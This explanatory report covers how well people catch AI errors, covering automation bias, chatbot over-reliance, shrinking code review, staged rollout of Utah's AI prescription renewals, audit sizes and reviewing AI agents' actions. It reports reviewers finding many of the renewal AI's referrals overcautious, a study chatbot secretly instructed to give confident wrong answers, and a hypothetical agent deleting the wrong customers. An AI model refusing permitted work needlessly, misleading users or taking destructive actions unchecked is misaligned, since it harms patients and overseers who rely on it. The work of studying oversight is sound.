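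Developers often estimate how well a selective system will work without running such an experiment, by combining the AI's results on the cases it keeps with old records of how people did on the rest. This assumes that people who know the AI has withheld its output will decide as they would if there were no AI. In the wildlife study, the message raised accuracy by 3.5 points. In the clinical study, overall diagnostic accuracy barely changed, but clinicians missed more of the conditions that needed treatment. An estimate from old records can therefore be too high or too low. The employer in the CV example, which put the cost of a fresh decision at $80, should measure that cost with recruiters who know that the model has withheld its answer.

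### When does a person add anything?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is in units of standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| People with AI, compared with | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
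| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows account for some of the disagreement between studies, though much of it remains unexplained. People improved on the AI's results when they were better than it at the task, and made those results worse when they were not as good. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

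In one study, the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People alone were right about 81% of bird photographs, and people with AI were right about 90%. Out of every 100 photographs, the AI got 27 wrong and people with AI got 10 wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or at least 63%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with AI were 69% accurate. People with AI must therefore have overturned at least four of the AI's right answers in every 100 reviews, and more if they corrected any wrong ones.

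Other experiments fit the pattern. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI did better than people alone and slightly better than people who saw its probabilities. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians alone did slightly better than the program. If we weight the two groups of predictions by their size, clinicians alone were right about 77% of the time, the program 75%, clinicians who saw every prediction 79%, and clinicians with selective prediction 81%.

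The experiments varied enormously, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so we can infer little from the average about other ways to divide the work. Results were better when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between fixed options, although the gain in creative tasks could be due to chance. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, we should expect more reviews to fall in the last row of the table, unless reviewers get only the cases where they still do better than the AI.

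### Adopting a chatbot's answer

Errors may be even harder to catch in a conversation with a chatbot, because the chatbot gives fluent reasons for its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. It had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident rationale.

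In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The participants adopted the chatbot's answer in place of their own reasoning, whereas someone using a calculator still decides what to calculate.

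The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without any help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one, because nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before answering, so there was no initial answer to compare. But we can estimate the effect from the averages. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points over all puzzles, and people consulted it on 53% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

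Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people started with high trust in an AI assistant and lowered it only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. Participants discussed five questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people relied on an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and on one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Many reviewers never get such feedback, because nobody tells them which of the outputs they approved were wrong.

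### Why reviewers miss errors

One mechanism is anchoring, in which the output becomes the starting point for the reviewer's judgment. In the wildlife study, seeing the model's guess increased agreement with it by about 12 percentage points when people were unsure and by about 5 when they were confident. Seeing the guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs where the guess was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points where the guess was right. People usually chose the right guesses even without seeing them, so there was less room for accuracy to rise than to fall.

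Errors are also much rarer at work than in these experiments. Suppose a recruiter checks 100 CVs a week from a model that is wrong on 3% of them, and catches 30% of the errors. The recruiter will notice about one error a week and conclude that the model is wrong about 1% of the time. If people lower their trust only when they see mistakes, as Jones and colleagues found, a poor reviewer will tend to trust the model too much and may check even less carefully. None of the experiments above had an error rate as low as 3%, so their catch rates may be too optimistic for ordinary work.

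Time pressure makes it harder for people to find the right answer, even after they notice a wrong one. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When these participants consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they followed it 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a time limit. But successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6%, mainly because more of the people who rejected the wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one.

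Reviewers may also be unable to see the evidence for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that look for security flaws in software, describes two kinds of error from earlier research on automation. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A recruiter who sees only the model's summary of a CV cannot notice a payroll job that the summary left out.

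Finally, reviewers may be afraid to override the system. If a recruiter thinks an output is 60% likely to be wrong, and wrongly accepting it would be as harmful as wrongly overriding it, the recruiter should override it. But if managers assign twice as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, a recruiter who wants to avoid blame will override only if the chance of error exceeds two-thirds. This seems plausible, especially where a reviewer can say "the system recommended it", but the experiments above did not test it.

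### When do explanations help?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations of AI output had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier experiments show that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

Both effects make sense if wrong outputs come with convincing explanations almost as often as right ones do. Suppose 90% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones have a convincing explanation. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that an output is right by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. If the output was 90% likely to be right before, it is now 91% likely. A reader who feels much more certain than that has become easier to mislead. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence, though the answers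 were no more accurate.

Suppose the model has to quote the line of the CV that lists the payroll job, and the recruiter looks it up. If the quotation checks out for 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a successful check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 9.5, raising the probability from 90% to almost 99%. The recruiter learns more from this explanation because few wrong answers pass the check.

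This works much better for a "yes" than for a "no", because a model can point to a payroll job in the CV but has nothing to point to if there isn't one. To check a "no", the recruiter has to read the whole CV, and the employer's rejections were the outputs that most needed review. The model could list every job it considered and explain why each did not count, which would at least show whether it had overlooked one.

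### What happens when output doubles?

At software companies, developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they become part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the company had roughly doubled output, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

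| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, about nine times as many went unreviewed.

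The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This may be because human review never caught many changes that developers would later have reverted, because the AI reviewers caught them instead, or because the AI wrote better code than people assumed.

Counting reversals also misses many problems. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than fix it. Suppose that developers revert 1% of changes for obvious faults, and that another 2% contain a subtle defect, of which one in twenty is reverted. If weaker review doubled the share with subtle defects to 4%, the share reverted would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. He et al. note that reversals can miss defects, incidents and code that has become hard to maintain.

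They therefore also looked at repairs. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than to submit a new feature. That check leaves out repairs by other people and problems that surface later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. These fixes might have repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time for, and the data don't show which.

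Other evidence suggests that this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for changes with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with AI use and 46% for the others, so a count of completed reviews would have missed most of the decline. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common.

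### Is review a formality or a safeguard?

There is a strong case that human review is often a formality. At the software company, human reviewers approved half of the pull requests without comment, both before and after output doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show whether it did. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. Such a review may be worse than none if an organisation uses a riskier system because a person signs off on its outputs.

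But some reviews in the same experiments worked. People who knew birds better than the AI corrected most of its errors, and clinicians did better with a program that withheld its worst predictions than they did alone. Average accuracy can also understate the value of review, because it weights every mistake equally. Suppose recruiters review 1,000 rejections, correct 20 wrong ones and overturn 30 right ones. Accuracy falls by one percentage point. But if turning away a qualified applicant costs $2,000 and an unnecessary interview costs $500, the reviews save $40,000 and add $15,000 in interview costs. After paying $10,000 for the recruiters' time, the employer still gains $15,000.

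Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether the reviewer can judge the cases they see more accurately than the system, and on which mistakes do the most harm. A reviewer who knows less than the system and has 30 seconds to look is unlikely to improve the results much, even if the written procedure requires their signature.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Feedback is one of the best-supported ways to help people catch errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback,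 but Jones and colleagues found a large effect of feedback with no comparable change in payment. Even with money and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% without it.

Most workplaces can't give reviewers the correct answer a few seconds after each decision, but they can plant errors. Someone adds outputs known to be wrong to the reviewer's queue, reveals them after the review, and removes any the reviewer missed before anyone acts on them. The case for this is indirect, since none of these experiments tested it at work, but planted errors would supply the missing feedback and make errors less rare. They also measure the reviewer's catch rate, if there are enough of them and they resemble the system's real mistakes. A recruiter who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence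 interval of 48% to 85%. If the recruiter catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance, and later work suggesting that reviewers may need some expertise to benefit. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the reviewer on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on 26 questions, including eight of the ten the AI got wrong. In practice, people and AI often fail on the same cases. If the reviewer is right on only half of the questions the AI gets wrong, comparing their answers would catch five errors instead of eight.

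Someone still has to settle those disagreements. In the example with unrelated mistakes, the AI is right in 18 of the 26, so always siding with the person would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. It would be better to recheck the evidence or ask a second person. Having the person judge first also takes nearly as much work as doing the task without AI, so it suits cases where an error would have serious consequences.

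Dratsch suggests showing the system's confidence, explaining how it reasons and making users feel accountable. In the meta-analysis, neither stated confidence nor explanations made a significant difference on average, which gives little support for either as a general remedy.

Reviewers need the raw inputs to catch omissions, but they can still miss errors when they have them, as the radiologists did with the mammograms and the clinicians did with X-rays, laboratory results and patient histories. People also miss errors when they have plenty of time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants without a time limit still followed three in four of the wrong answers they got. More time does make people who reject a wrong answer more likely to find the right one, which is a good reason to cap the number of cases per reviewer before output doubles.

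Reviewers also need the authority to override the system. Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. The participants in these experiments had full control over their answers and still accepted many errors, so having that authority does not guarantee that people will use it. An employer can check how often reviewers overturn the system's answers. If a model is wrong on 3% of CVs and a recruiter has approved 1,000 of its answers without overturning any, the recruiter has accepted about 30 errors.

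## How does a system move from reviewed outputs to direct action?

Organisations usually review most of a new system's outputs at first, then review fewer as evidence of its reliability builds up. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard, because a record collected under review can make a system look better than it is.

### The usual stages

| Stage | What happens to an output | Evidence that should open the stage |
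|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody sees it, and staff work as before | Tests that cover this kind of case |
| Full review | A person checks every output before anyone uses it | A low enough error rate in silent running for reviewers to cope |
| Selective review | A person checks some outputs, and the rest go straight through | A low error rate among the outputs that will skip review |
| Direct action with audits | People use it at once, and someone checks a random sample later | A low error rate across the whole validated scope, and a tested way to bring review back |

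A clinic might test a retinal program by silent running for three months while a specialist grades every photograph as usual. The specialist never sees the program's results, so automation bias can't affect the comparison. The clinic learns the program's local error rate without risk to patients, but not how staff will respond to its outputs.

Full review shows how staff respond, but reviewers miss some errors, and each missed error is recorded as a success. If a system is wrong on 3% of cases and its reviewers catch 30% of the errors, there is about a 10% chance that they will find no errors in 250 outputs. A good safeguard is to have some reviewers judge a random share of the cases before they see the output.

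Some organisations add a stage in which outputs take effect immediately and a person checks each one soon afterwards. This suits tasks where someone can still reverse a mistake.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

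The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

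Utah's signed agreement on AI prescription renewals initially required only 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported the requirement as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

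The change matters because the pilot covered 191 drugs. Reviewing only 250 cases would have averaged little more than one per drug, so even a perfect record would have been little evidence about any one drug.

No group appears to have advanced yet. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

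Reviewing doctors have also disagreed with some of the AI's decisions. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

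Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher approval rate of 97%, which counts every renewal that at least one of two doctors approved. But the second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of renewals.

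Doctronic's agreement lists how often its AI agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Its 91% agreement rate would fall short of the pass marks in two other Utah pilots. Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy briefing. For Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne creams and gels, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives a pass mark of 95% with no missed "hard stops" (cases that the AI must hand to a doctor).

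Doctors also disagree with each other, so a low agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that the AI made many errors. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. If two doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, even an excellent system will probably fail a test that requires 98% agreement with one of them. The severity of the disagreements is therefore more useful to know than their frequency. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes early reports in which no disagreement carried more than "minor-to-moderate" risk.

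The record has two larger weaknesses. Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments, although the state has started an independent review. Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor may have had no way to notice.

### What 250 clean reviews would show

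Suppose reviewers checked 250 renewals for a group of drugs and found no errors. By the 3/n rule, the error rate would be below about 1.2%, which still allows up to about 120 wrong renewals in 10,000.

Even this assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n reviews with no errors found is about 3 ÷ (n × d). With 250 reviews, that is 1.7% if reviewers catch 70% of errors and 4% if they catch 30%.

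A pass mark below 100% is easier to meet but allows more errors. Legion's requirement permits four disagreements in 250 cases. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass about 89% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time. Legion's next stage, with 1,000 cases and a stricter limit, would probably catch the worse system, but that system's renewals would already be going straight to pharmacies.

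### One radiologist or two

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested selective review on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, all with access to the score.

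Lång and colleagues published a planned safety check in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, covering the first 80,000 women. They had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening had to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it detected 6.1. Hernström and colleagues reported the full screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the follow-up results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

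| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. These results alone would not have proved it safe, because some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due, are better evidence because they include the cancers that screening missed.

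The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval was below the 20% increase that the trial had set as the limit for calling the new procedure no worse. This is strong evidence that the reduction in work did not lead to many more missed cancers, but only weak evidence that AI reduced their number.

MASAI is persuasive because it compared two complete ways of working. Its results include the effect of any automation bias among the radiologists who saw the AI's scores, which silent running would have left out. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the results don't support direct action. The trial also used only one AI program and one type of mammography machine, in one part of Sweden.

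### Retinal screening without a specialist

IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the retinal program whose scope statement appeared earlier, acts directly, so no specialist has to review the photographs first. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

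The evidence for this came from a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States (Abràmoff and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2018). The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before. An independent reading centre judged each patient's disease from more extensive images, without using the program's answer.

The program detected 173 of 198 patients with more-than-mild disease. This sensitivity of about 87% was above the trial's goal of 85%, but its 95% confidence interval extended down to about 82%. The program cleared about 90% of the other patients, and it could give a result for 96% of patients with usable reference images.

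This trial served the same purpose as silent running. Independent graders supplied a reference answer for each patient, which makes the evidence much stronger than a count of outputs that reviewers had approved. The evidence applies only to the system version, camera and kind of patient in the trial.

Later results depended heavily on the setting. In 2021 Shah and colleagues reported a test on 2,680 people in Valencia, Spain, using human grading of photographs as the standard. The program flagged all 111 patients who needed referral, but also about 18% of the rest. Because only 4% of those tested needed referral, about four in five positive results were false alarms. A clinic in such a setting could reasonably act directly on negative results and have someone check the positives before sending patients on a long journey.

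### Errors that nobody observes

Once a clinic acts directly on an AI's retinal screening results, it stops learning about some of the AI's mistakes. Specialists see the patients who test positive and discover any false alarms, but patients who test negative go home without anyone checking for missed disease.

In the invented clinic where 100 of 10,000 patients had the disease, the screening tool found 90 and missed 10. The clinic's records would show 90 confirmed cases and no known misses, so the tool would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90%. Checking a sample of the negative results would correct this, but the 10 missed patients are spread among 9,415 negatives, so a specialist would have to examine about 2,800 patients to find three of the missed cases.

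Prescription renewals have a similar problem. Patients may complain about a bad reaction but not notice that they are staying on a drug that no longer works. An absence of reported incidents in Utah is therefore better evidence against sudden harm than against slow harm. MASAI avoided much of this problem by following women for about two years after a clear result.

### How large should an audit be?

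The precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of cases checked, not the percentage. If an AI handles 200 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers ten. Even if all ten are correct, the error rate could be as high as 26%. With 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers 1,000, and finding no errors limits the error rate to about 0.3%. The 5% to 10% in Doctronic's agreement could therefore be far too few cases or more than enough, so a minimum number of cases would be a better requirement.

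To estimate an error rate e to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) ÷ m²

cases. For an error rate of about 3% and a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 1,100. The auditor needs that many for each group of cases that gets its own estimate.

The sample also has to be random. An audit of only the cases that the system flagged as doubtful misses every error in the cases where it was confident, even though the flagged cases contain more errors per case. Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 outputs and 100 of those are wrong. If 95 of the other 9,500 are also wrong, the audit misses nearly half of all the errors. It would give the same result if 950 of the unflagged outputs were wrong.

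A better plan is to check all the flagged outputs and a random 300 of the rest. If 3 of the 300 are wrong, the best estimate is 95 errors among the unflagged outputs, with a range of about 32 to 275. Doctronic's agreement uses this approach, with a monthly sample of renewals and a separate quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to doctors.

An audit measures errors but prevents few of them. If doctors check 10% of renewals, they have a 10% chance of seeing any particular dangerous one. Seven dangerous renewals would have to occur before the doctors were more likely than not to have seen at least one.

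### What should send a system back?

An organisation should decide in advance when it will restore full review, because by the time errors appear, staff may have other work and managers may be relying on the savings. For example, it could audit 100 outputs a month, accept an error rate of 1% and restore full review after any month with four or more errors. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, there would be a 74% chance of restoring review after the first month. If it only doubled to 2%, restoring review would take about seven months on average, so the organisation should also add up the errors over longer periods.

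Review should resume after some changes, even if no errors have appeared. A new site may have different patients and equipment, so the system should run silently there first. If drift detection shows that the inputs have changed, people can review the affected cases while someone looks for the cause.

After a software update, engineers can often run the new version on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the old ones. If only 60 of 5,000 differ, reviewers can concentrate on those 60. This works for a program that reads photographs, but less well for an AI that interviews patients, because the new version may ask questions that the earlier patients were never asked.

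Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" it uses in Utah to approve more renewals, since reviewers found many referrals overcautious. That might help patients, but the earlier version would have sent these newly approved renewals to a doctor. The earlier 91% agreement is therefore no evidence about them, and they need their own full review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, has warned more generally that vendors may make large changes to a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it got at first.

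Utah's AI office requires companies running its pilots that diagnose and treat patients, such as Nolla, to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. Such an event immediately pauses direct action and restores review of every case. The rule is sensible, but it applies only to harm that somebody notices.

### Remove review sooner, or wait?

The argument for moving faster is that delay and human error also harm people. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If clinicians do often renew prescriptions this way, the AI's interview may be more thorough than the practice it would replace. Doctronic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the state does not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The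 AI may also shorten fewer delays than the company hopes. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) expects that many patients will learn from the pharmacy that they have run out of refills, and that the pharmacy may still contact their usual doctor.

Retinal screening provides better evidence of the harm from waiting. In a trial published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Wolf and colleagues offered 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 either an immediate examination by the autonomous program or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. A test that detects 87% of cases and reaches everyone finds far more disease than a perfect test that reaches 22%. However, the participants were younger than the patients US regulators had authorised the program for, so its accuracy in adults may not carry over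 to them.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. It argued that each refill is an opportunity to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment people can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill decision. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it can't justify phase two, in which the renewal goes out before a doctor sees it.

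The two sides would need to know rates like the ones in this invented example. Suppose that waiting for review makes 2% of patients miss doses and seriously harms one in a hundred of those, or two people in every 10,000 renewals. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of wrong renewals, and one in 20 wrong renewals would seriously harm the patient. Review then does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong on more than about 0.57% of renewals. Because these reviewers miss 30% of errors, it would take about 750 reviews with no errors found to show that the AI's error rate is below this, so 250 would not be enough.

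Rare disasters are even harder to detect through review. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a fatal drug interaction, there would be only a 12% chance of at least one such case among the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases. Showing that the rate was lower than that would take about 30,000 cases, even with perfect reviewers. Fixed rules protect better against such cases, for example by banning certain drugs or requiring that certain patients be passed to a doctor. Utah has already removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list.

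The number of reviews should also depend on how much harm an error could do. Doctronic's list includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban. Under the revised rule, every group of drugs needs the same 250 prescriptions before it can advance. That is probably more than enough for vitamins and far too few for blood thinners.

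## How does the question change when the output is an action by an AI agent?

Doctronic's AI makes one recommendation per renewal, and a doctor can judge it before the pharmacy fills the prescription. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a database. It works on a task by taking one action after another.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent might look up how the database is organised, write a rule for spotting duplicates, fix a mistake in the rule, run the deletion and report that it has finished. That can take dozens of intermediate outputs, although the shop asked only for the end result. The agent gathers most of its own inputs, so nobody can compare them with a scope statement in advance. The deletion takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, perhaps before anyone reviews it, and the overseer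 may first hear about it from the agent they are supposed to check.

### How errors accumulate

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a 50-step task successfully is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 200 steps, it is 13%. To succeed on 95% of 50-step tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself, but agents often do. When a command fails, the agent usually gets an error message and can try something else. If it repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the chance of success rises to 90%. The mistakes that remain are probably ones that cause no error message, such as deleting the wrong customer's record, and these are also harder for the overseer to notice.

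The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose an agent does nine out of ten tasks perfectly but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of that task's steps wrong. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes 90% of tasks instead of 61%. Dependence can also lower the success rate, because an agent that is 99% accurate on isolated steps may do worse at step 40 if it is building on an error from step 3.

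Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the simple model, in which every hour of work carries the same independent risk of failure, is too pessimistic about longer tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the simple model, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks may also be of a different kind, and success rates differed greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An overseer should therefore measure success on whole tasks of the relevant kind rather than multiply success rates for single steps.

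### Where to place the review

Even a capable agent can be supervised. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. An organisation can review an agent's work at four points.

| Point of review | What it is good at catching | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts, on the plan | A misunderstood request | The agent can still carry out a good plan badly |
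| Before chosen actions | A harmful command | Frequent requests wear people out |
| At checkpoints | Errors that later steps would build on | Actions since the last checkpoint have already taken effect |
| On the finished result | Parts that don't work together | Some harm may be permanent |

As with other outputs, whether to review an agent's action first depends on whether someone can undo it, but it also depends on how many people or systems the action affects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that combines the two. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own computer scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An action near the top of the scale needs review before the agent takes it, while review of an action near the bottom can wait until the work is finished.

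The effort of checking matters too. An email to 200,000 customers takes a minute to read and can't be recalled once sent, so a person should read it first. Review of an internal report can wait until the draft is finished, because reading the finished version is easier than following 50 edits. Checkpoints suit long tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is about 10%, but a reviewer who checks after every tenth step has to send back only those ten steps.

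### An example: deleting duplicate customers

Suppose the shop has 200,000 customer records, and the agent plans to treat any two with the same email address as duplicates and delete one of them. A person who reads this plan may point out that couples often share an email address. Reading the plan takes five minutes and is the best chance to catch the mistake, because the deletion command will look normal to anyone who has not questioned the rule.

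With a better rule, the agent first runs the deletion on a copy of the database and lists the 4,000 records it would remove, so staff can review them before the real deletion. If staff check a random 300 and find none wrong, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below 1%, so up to about 40 customers could still be wrongly deleted.

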